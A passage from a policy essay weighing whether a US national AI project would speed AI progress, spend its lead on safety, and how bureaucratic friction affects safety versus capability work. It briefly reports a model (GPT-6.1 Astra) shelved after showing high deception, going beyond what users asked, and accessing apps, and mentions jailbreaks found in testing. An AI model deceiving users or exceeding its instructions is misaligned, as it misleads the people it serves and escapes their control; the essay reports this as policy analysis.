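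Of the three, only a single national project could plausibly bring a particular model forward by several months, but it is also the only one that could lose half a year before it started. A government that wanted one large training run soon would have some reason to choose it. The case is much weaker for a government that wanted the fastest progress over a decade, unless it expected private investment to collapse.

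### If AI is about to take over AI research

Private development is speeding up, which makes the months in the formula more valuable. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

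The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if they include other laboratories' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate is still better evidence than the companies' own statements about their speed, because it comes from an outside group.

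METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If they are right, pooling chips now saves less time than it used to. Suppose a fourfold increase in compute was once worth 6 months of total progress. If the companies now make the same progress in half the time, that increase is worth only 3 months, while a 6-month interruption still causes a 6-month delay. A merged project would then start 3 months behind (g = 3, d = 6).

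In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", forecast much greater acceleration. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

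Suppose a takeover began on January 1, 2027, with d at 6 and f at 0.8. The table compares when the project and the private companies would reach the same milestone. It assumes that work stops completely for 6 months and that the full gain from pooling arrives the next day. The second assumption favors the project, since a large training run takes about 100 days.

| When private companies would reach the milestone | Project with g = 12 | Project with g = 3 |
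|---|---|---|
| End of February 2027 | 4 months late | 4 months late |
| Start of September 2027 | 2 months early | 4 months late |
| Mid-2028 | 4.5 months early | 7 months late |
| End of 2029 | Same time | 11 months late |
| End of 2031 | 6 months late | 17 months late |

If the earliest date is right, the size of the gain would not matter, because the companies would finish while the project was still reorganizing. A delay would also do more damage if AI progress keeps speeding up further progress. A project that is always 6 months behind falls further behind in capability each time the pace doubles, since the companies get twice as much done in those 6 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in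 its study of Anthropic.

If Washington acts only after it sees the danger, it may act at a bad time. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a transition would be most disruptive then. A reader of the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* thinks government control is more plausible if AI can do many jobs before it can do research, because the economic shock would warn governments while they still had time to take control of the largest computers.

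Automation could also help the project once it was running. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they stress that this takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. For instance, if staff and compute contribute equally, AI would have to add as much work as nearly tripling the staff would (1.7², or 2.9). A short timeline makes the transition a bigger setback, but it could also push f above 1 for a project that got through the transition quickly, because research would depend less on staff and more on chips.

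These forecasts may be wrong by years. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of the group's model assigned less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. A model with an error that large could also be wrong in the other direction. The new dates rely heavily on one company's recent trend on tasks with clear answers.

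In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor et al. expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will take much longer to change how they work, and that AI will affect society only as fast as they do.

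On this view, a 6-month transition would matter less and the project's later speed would matter more, because the important changes would be spread over many years. Over ten years, the difference between an f of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is 12 months, which equals the high estimate for pooling. Speed at the frontier would also be a poor measure of success, because a secret project could finish a better model early but delay the benefits of AI by no longer serving hospitals and businesses.

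METR's evidence makes a short timeline plausible enough that a government should not assume it has years to reorganize, although 2027 is not certain. The two views differ mainly on whether progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to choosing research problems and judging results. Repeated tests like Kapoor and colleagues' could settle this question before a merger was complete.

### How would a rival respond?

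A takeover that sped up American AI would increase the American lead only if China gained less time in response. China's gain would depend less on its total compute than on how that compute is divided among companies and how fast it grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, a merger that quadruples the largest developer's compute equals 12 months of growth. If export controls limited a rival to doubling its compute each year, the same merger would equal 24 months of its growth. A country with fewer chips could therefore gain more time by merging its developers, even though its project would remain smaller.

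A transition would also disrupt China's AI development, and China might lose some of the competition that has served it well. Forethought suggests the US lead could still grow if China has too little compute to compete or if the American merger is surprisingly efficient. Neither is certain enough to plan around.

Barnett and Scher agree in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that centralization could speed up an American project and extend its lead. But they warn that other countries might see the project as an attempt to build a decisive weapon. China could respond by racing or by threatening to sabotage the project. Helping private companies with infrastructure would look more like business as usual and alarm China less. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, and they consider both routes too dangerous.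 Their point about provocation still holds for someone who wants America to win, because America's lead could grow more from a small gain that China ignored than from a large one that China matched.

The crisis that led to a national project could also cut off its supply of chips. Berg and Ho point out that a project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia would be less able to deliver the chips the project needed. g would still include the chips already in the country, but later growth could be much slower. The war would also slow private companies, so f might fall less than the project's actual speed.

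Theft could erase a lead, however the country gained it. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Suppose America is 8 months ahead, and China can steal a finished model and put it to use within 3 months. America's usable lead is then 3 months, even if pooling adds another 6 months to the original 8.

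It is unclear whether one project would be easier to protect. A commenter on Forethought's note imagined that spies had a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project. If three separate projects each attracted less effort and faced a 33 percent chance, the chance of at least one theft would be 70 percent (1 − 0.67³). The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the break-ins as independent and any one of the three models as equally useful to steal. Replying to another reader, a co-author expected that the government could provide strong security to two to five projects. If that is right, the government could protect the American lead without a merger and without most of the transition delay.

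## Would a single project spend its lead on safety?

If a merger left the United States further ahead of China, the project's leaders could keep going at full speed and finish even further ahead, or give up part of the lead to do safety work that a developer in a close race would skip.

### What a lead can buy

A project could use its lead to scale up more slowly. Compute usually grows fourfold a year, so a project that only doubled its compute would end the year six months behind where it could have been. It could also test each model for longer before anyone uses it. Or it could save its lead until a model shows a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and stop then.

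A project that was nine months ahead could test three models for an extra month each, pause for four months when it reached a dangerous capability, and still be two months ahead. If it had first spent a year doubling its compute instead of quadrupling it, it would have only three months of that lead left for testing and pausing.

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers could then study the system they are worried about instead of guessing about it. That is a reason to save the lead for late in the race, if leaders can recognize the right moment. A pause improves safety only if safety researchers have the people and compute to keep working through it.

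### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much caution a developer can exercise without being overtaken by close rivals.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
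| e | Enmity, from 0 (a rival's success is as good as one's own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. It then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, both teams know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.7. To beat that, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it a 40 percent chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, A has an 80 percent chance of a success worth 0.5 to B. Both options are worth 0.4 to B, so B gains nothing by cutting its safety. If A were any more careful, B would gain by racing, so A accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster.

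In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If enmity were 1, A's safety level would be only 0.4, and the risk of disaster would be 60 percent.

The next table shows averages over all the capabilities teams might have, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
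|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay there. In the two-team case, a team that knows nothing gains nothing by cutting safety. Lowering its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also raises the risk of disaster by half a point, because the team would have won half the time anyway.

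More teams usually raise the risk too, because the best two are likely to be closer together. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model gives some support to a merger. If five American developers merged into one project, leaving one in the US and one in China, and each knew the other's capability, the risk would fall from 72 percent to 42 percent. A secret project might lower it further by hiding American progress from China, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

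Nobody knows e or µ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers can change their safety level after each test, and a developer in third place can still have an accident.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the threat of a larger disaster doesn't make the competitors more careful. If a failed AI would ruin both countries, neither can protect itself by staying behind, because its rival's AI could fail just as badly. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect when each country deploys. A single planner responsible for both countries would wait longer, because it would count both countries' losses.

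A merger would create such a planner for the American companies, but the national project would still face China. Tan's result also depends on the assumption that waiting does not change the danger. If a few more months of work made the American system much safer, and China was not about to deploy its own, waiting would protect both countries.

### The case for a national lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the safety argument for a government project. He thinks the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but that private companies would have to coordinate to do it. He also argues that the lead has to be secure. If China has stolen the model, American caution achieves little, because China's precautions matter just as much.

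His point about coordination holds even if a merger doesn't speed up American AI. Suppose the two best American companies are two months apart and China is eight months behind the leader. The leading company can pause for only two months before its American rival passes it. A merged project could pause for eight months before China passed it.

Regulation could achieve the same thing without a merger if officials made every American developer stop at the same threshold. Hadshar and Davidson think regulating the bad effects of racing is quite feasible. Aschenbrenner fears that regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He imagines leaders deciding whether ambiguous safety results justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as they learn from intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government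 project would handle this competently, but he trusts startups even less.

### Would a project built to win agree to wait?

Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project founded to beat China would be harder to pause. In the race model, this would mean that the project raises enmity (e) as well as the lead. If the lead grew from 0.4 to 0.6 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

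Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would want to spend the lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the plan while accepting, for the sake of argument, its premise that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They say China would then have good reason to attack or sabotage an American project that was clearly about to succeed. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and there would be no spare months for safety. Theft could also keep the race close. A lead big enough to allow a long pause is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack.

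They see two further dangers. An advantage that large probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to find ways of controlling it. And if researchers did control it, the few people in charge could use it to overpower the rest of their country.

The argument is strongest against people who, like Aschenbrenner, share its assumption about military advantage. If AI brought only gradual military gains, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race. China might also doubt that an attack would work, or decide that war with a nuclear power was worse than coming second.

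Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers restraint if the other also holds back. Their payoff table appears to swap two numbers, because as printed it makes restraint the better choice whatever the other country does. The table below reverses those two numbers and lists the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
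| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. But someone who valued winning at 12 instead of 2 would race whatever China did. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mostly about how much winning is worth, and a bigger American lead would not resolve that disagreement.

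### Fewer attempts or better examples?

A merger could also improve safety by reducing the number of developers who might make a fatal mistake. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which several groups judge independently whether something is safe and the least cautious one determines what happens. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a catastrophic model is safe. With five American developers and one Chinese developer, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶). With one project in each country, it is 19 percent.

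The real difference would be smaller, because developers that use similar tests tend to miss the same problems. A merged project might also be more careless than the average company, since no competitor would have a reason to expose its mistakes. But its chance of error would have to rise from 10 percent to 41 percent to cancel the benefit in this example.

The usual reply is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which Hadshar and Davidson call a "race to the top". Companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer products because customers want them and can tell the difference. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its own version that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

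Developers can copy a safety policy more easily than they can accept a delay that hurts them. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that these policies often leave their danger thresholds vague. Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, which is when its example of caution would matter most.

### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In November 1944, the project's intelligence mission in Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the next month. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

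Everyone else kept working. Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Groves wanted to test the bomb in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, and the Army tested it the day before the conference opened. The Army had prepared to evacuate nearby residents if fallout became dangerous, but it did not warn them beforehand.

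Some scientists objected. A group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan and warned of an arms race. Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Interim Committee, the civilian body that advised Truman on the bomb, had a panel of four physicists, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they were not full members and that the committee did not have to follow their advice.

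The case is an imperfect test because the war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a day, and American leaders had considered using the bomb against Japan well before Germany's defeat. Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves say in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. But the case does show that a project can easily outlast the race that justified it. By 1945 the government had spent almost $2 billion and built an organization whose leaders wanted to finish the bomb and had other uses for it.

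The project's scientists did take one extreme risk seriously. In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it could not and carried on. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later said that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than risking the end of humanity. But the check took little time, so it doesn't show that the project would have accepted a six-month delay.

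The United States then had four years as the only country with the bomb, and it used them both to seek an agreement and to build more weapons. In June 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but it kept its bombs in the meantime and tested two more that July. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* that the American monopoly led to an arms race, and that President Kennedy later put the danger in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

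### Apollo after the fire

NASA behaved very differently after a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft on January 27, 1967. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA stopped crewed Apollo flights for more than 20 months. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and used a mix of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin for launch.

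NASA paused crewed flights in the middle of a race, with less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline, and still landed on the Moon five months early. The pause delayed the program less than it might appear, because other work continued. NASA flew the Saturn V twice without a crew, and Grumman needed the time to finish the lunar lander.

The Soviet Union also stopped flying crews after Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of his Soyuz spacecraft in April 1967, and did not resume for 18 months. Neither country had agreed to wait for the other, so each risked falling behind.

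But NASA stopped only after a fire had killed three men in public view. In late 1965 the program's director, Samuel Phillips, had reviewed the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation, and found poor workmanship and missed schedules, but NASA did not pause. After the fire, Congress held hearings and senators demanded to see the review. A secret AI project might face much less outside pressure, and if people lost control of a superintelligent system, there might be nobody left who could investigate.

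### A private company holds back

OpenAI gave a recent example of private restraint on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. OpenAI had planned to put it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

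This is evidence that competition doesn't always make companies ignore safety. No law required OpenAI to act, no disaster had happened, and several rivals stood to gain. OpenAI did better than NASA in one respect, because it acted on warnings from tests.

But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so it already had a new flagship to sell. Customers also dislike software that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

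Canceling a release is also a smaller step than stopping development. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when released, but OpenAI did not commit in the announcement to stop training stronger models.

### Rules for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would make a government project depend less on its leaders' good intentions. She wants the project to decide in advance which capabilities would force it to stop. Staff would test for those capabilities regularly and whenever compute grew by a set amount. OpenAI's policy already required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, which also counts better methods. Anthropic's required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A merged project could apply a single standard without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake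 it.

Even a junior researcher could stop a training run by telling one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so a dangerous model could not talk them out of the halt. The researcher might have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. Some false alarms would be inevitable, and the system might help a saboteur, but quick review would limit the damage.

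A board of civilian technical experts would have the final say on each major step, such as training a large model or letting staff use it for research. Developers would first have to give the board a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The board could approve a step only by a supermajority. If it had five members and needed two-thirds of them, any two could block a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects a project following these rules would have to pause.

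The audit she proposes would be less independent than the board. An internal team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its rules, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step. It should be harder to adjust that estimate to suit the schedule if the people who make it don't also decide whether to accept the risk.

### Who could make the project stop?

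Congress would have to give the board its power, because existing oversight bodies are weaker. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants, and the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding authority, but mostly over private companies.

A government can discipline a private developer more easily than itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that got it to switch off two models. If the same administration ran the developer, officials who wanted to stop it would have to oppose the president they worked for, who wanted it to win. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Nuclear weapons plants oversaw their own safety for even longer, and some, including Hanford,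 badly contaminated the land around them. Congress did not create a safety board for those plants until 1988.

A determined president could also replace the people who objected. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. That June, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president would be even more tempted to fire members of a board that could stop the country's most important military project.

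Courts would have trouble helping, because outsiders could rarely learn enough about a classified project to sue. Congress could cut off the money, but it would have fewer chances to do so if the project were funded several years in advance, which would help the project move fast. Researchers could refuse to continue, but their refusal would matter less as AI took over more of their work.

China might be the strongest outside check if it could see whether the Americans had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop ways to verify an agreement to limit AI, such as monitoring electricity use or building controls into chips. The race model suggests that knowing more about a rival can make both sides less careful when they have no agreement. Under an agreement, the same knowledge would let each side hold back without trusting the other, and an American president who broke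 the agreement would risk restarting the race.

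## Would friction slow safety work as much as capability work?

The safety margin equals the rate at which people finish safety work multiplied by the time AI takes to reach a given capability. Suppose researchers complete five useful safety studies a month, and private companies will reach a dangerous capability in 20 months. The margin is then 100 studies. Friction, meaning delay from procedures such as approvals, clearances and audits, can change both the rate and the time. If it multiplies the rate of capability progress by *a* and the rate of safety work by *b*, it multiplies the margin by *b* ÷ *a*.

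| Case | *a* | *b* | Months to the capability | Studies finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 1 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Friction slows both equally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25 | 100 |
| Friction mostly slows safety work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Friction mostly slows capability work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 160 |
| Pooling speeds up capability, friction slows safety work | 1.2 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

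In the third case, AI arrives five months later with only 62.5 percent of the safety work done, so development is slower and less safe. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* in the same organization, and the evidence for each is indirect. The formula also gives all safety work equal weight, although researchers can do some of it only once they have a very capable model to study.

### Work that gains from any delay

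Safety researchers outside a national project would keep working while the project waited for approvals. Suppose universities, nonprofits and foreign institutes produce three of the five monthly safety studies, and friction halves only the project's output, from two a month to one. Over 25 months, the outsiders would finish 75 studies and the project 25. That total of 100 is the same as in 20 months without friction, so the extra five months would make up for the slower work. If outsiders produced only one of the five, the total after 25 months would be 75.

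Outside research may matter more than people inside the companies think. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had expected most of the safety research he cared about to fit better inside a developer, and that he was wrong. He says company teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that those strategies may not be enough. He has a stake in this view because he is about to start a nonprofit, but he has worked both at a developer and in government.

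Legislation also takes calendar time. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the government's AI testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If AI progress slowed, Congress would have more time to pass such bills before the next big jump in capability.

The government might not use the time gained by slowing capability work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the news site Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that nothing may happen until a more capable model frightens or hurts people. If he is right, a delay in capability would also delay the event that gets a law passed.

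### Hiring and clearances

Slow hiring probably hurts safety work more than capability work, because much of safety work depends more on people than on chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, drew up an $84 million yearly budget for the US testing center, with only about 7 percent, or less than $6 million, going to compute. OpenAI expects to spend more than 8,000 times that amount on compute in 2026.

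Suppose again that research output is staff times compute, each raised to a power. For safety work, the power is 0.8 for staff and 0.2 for compute. For capability work, it is 0.4 for staff and 0.6 for compute. A hiring rule that halved both teams would cut safety output to 57 percent of its former level and capability output to 76 percent, so the ratio of safety to capability output would fall by 24 percent. A purchasing rule that halved everyone's chips would raise that ratio by 32 percent. These powers are invented, and some safety research needs far more compute than testing does.

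Britain has shown that a government can remove some of this friction. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission enforces fair and open competition for government jobs, which takes much longer. After the UK institute approached it in 2024, the commission let the institute appoint a few specialists without open competition, then expanded the pilot as the institute reported on its use of the exemption. The commission gives no figure for the time saved. Candidates for technical jobs still face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute, so hiring probably still takes more than a week.

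Slow hiring also holds back teams that build AI. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit in the same department, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. The department mainly blamed recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. But the incubator makes tools for officials, so its delays are weak evidence of how fast a government could staff a frontier laboratory.

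Security clearances, which take about eight months at the top-secret level, would delay safety and capability staff inside a project equally. But safety work also relies on outsiders, who would need clearances to see the model. The UK institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and vets only some of them. An American project that admitted only cleared citizens would shut out nearly all of the institute's technical staff unless it made an exception.

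A state project could probably move faster than a company on one part of safety work, testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The people who know most about those weapons often work for the government and already have clearances. IFP expects the US center to develop such tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments.

### Chips, secrecy and review

Delays in buying chips would mainly hold up capability work, since the largest training runs need the most chips. But once the chips arrived, the project's leaders would decide how to divide them. Irving says some safety research is easiest inside a developer because it needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. Those researchers would compete directly for chips with the team building the next model. Their share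 of the chips would matter more once AI systems did most of the research, because chips would then partly replace staff.

Secrecy would probably slow safety work more. A capability team can find most of what it needs inside the project, but outsiders find many safety problems by attacking a model. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the UK institute had tested more than 30 leading models. The institute's biological-misuse tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a private company, published a benchmark for chemistry risks in October 2026 through a partnership with the US center. Under a classified project, each of these arrangements would need someone's permission.

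Even without classification, access can be slow. IFP says that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still couldn't use it.

A merger would also remove some secrecy between rival companies. This would probably help capability teams more than safety teams, because the companies already publish a good deal of their safety research.

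Whether review slows safety work as much as capability work depends on what needs approval. If the project needed approval before each large training run, capability work would slow while safety researchers remained free to keep studying the current model. Requiring clearance for every safety finding before other teams could read it would instead slow safety work and leave capability work free to continue.

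A government could avoid delaying urgent safety findings by building a dedicated channel for them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a channel that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report. Recipients would still have to act on the warnings they received.

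### Two public testing bodies

The British and American testing bodies are the closest thing to direct evidence of how well a state does AI safety work. The US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Because neither body builds frontier models, they can show how a government treats safety work but not how it would treat capability work alongside it.

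| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million, or almost $90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
| Access to new models | Before release, by agreement with developers | Before release, by voluntary agreement |
| Hiring | Exempt from open competition for some posts | Two teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, not hiring as of September 2026 |

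The UK funding figure comes from the AI Security Institute, which also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. The US figures differ because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the yearly appropriation, while IFP and Transformer add half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The hiring freeze on the two teams appears on a careers page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses the center.

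The gap shows in the published results. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The US center may have reported some findings privately, and Transformer notes that the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

Most of the US center's troubles don't come from friction such as slow paperwork. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two senior officials to ask about it. NIST as a whole has lost more than 700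 positions since President Trump took office in 2025, CyberScoop (2026) reports.

Procedure limits how quickly the center can grow. Some House members wanted to authorize close to $100 million a year for it, but a rule capped their bill at $20 million. The administration's request would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to a NIST budget presentation (2026). That would roughly pay for what IFP calls a "limited" center, which could run basic tests but would have to skip many of its other assigned tasks. Meanwhile, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute.

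Friction at the UK institute has fallen over time. Irving says that people in government gave it more freedom as it produced results, and the Civil Service Commission calls much the same process "earned autonomy". Such an improvement would help a long project more than a short one. Suppose *a* is always 0.8, while *b* is 0.5 in the first year and 0.9 afterward. If the companies would have taken four years to reach a capability, the project takes five and finishes about 2.5 percent more safety work than they would have. If they would have taken one year, the project takes 15 months and finishes 27.5 percent less safety work.

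### Do exemptions cover only the main goal?

Crash programs get their speed partly from exemptions, and officials seem likely to grant them to the people building the technology while leaving everyone else under the normal rules. That could be worse for safety than having no exemptions. If normal rules slowed both safety and capability work to 0.7 of their private speed, the margin would stay the same. If exemptions then raised only the capability teams' speed to 0.95, the margin would fall to 74 percent of that.

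The Pentagon's faster route for buying weapons fits this pattern, since few of the programs using it had completed or planned key cybersecurity assessments before their next phase. It is unclear whether the Manhattan Project gave the doctors who monitored radiation the same priority for supplies as the engineers building the plants.

Operation Warp Speed is a better comparison because it had to show that its vaccines were safe. It kept the large final trials, and regulators sped up their reviews. Safety testing got special treatment because companies couldn't sell vaccines without it. The program was less careful about its factories, as the contamination at Emergent's plant showed.

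The UK institute's hiring exemption is also evidence that governments will waive rules for safety work, not just for capability work. But the institute didn't compete with a capability program in the same government, and AI safety was itself the priority. In both countries, leaders seem to give special treatment to whatever they most want. In an American project set up to beat China, that would be capability, unless the law required safety work to be finished before each training run.

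Private resources can follow the same priorities. Companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program for science, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). That is 240 times the testing center's yearly appropriation. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and safety projects can attract them too. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

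### Does required testing help?

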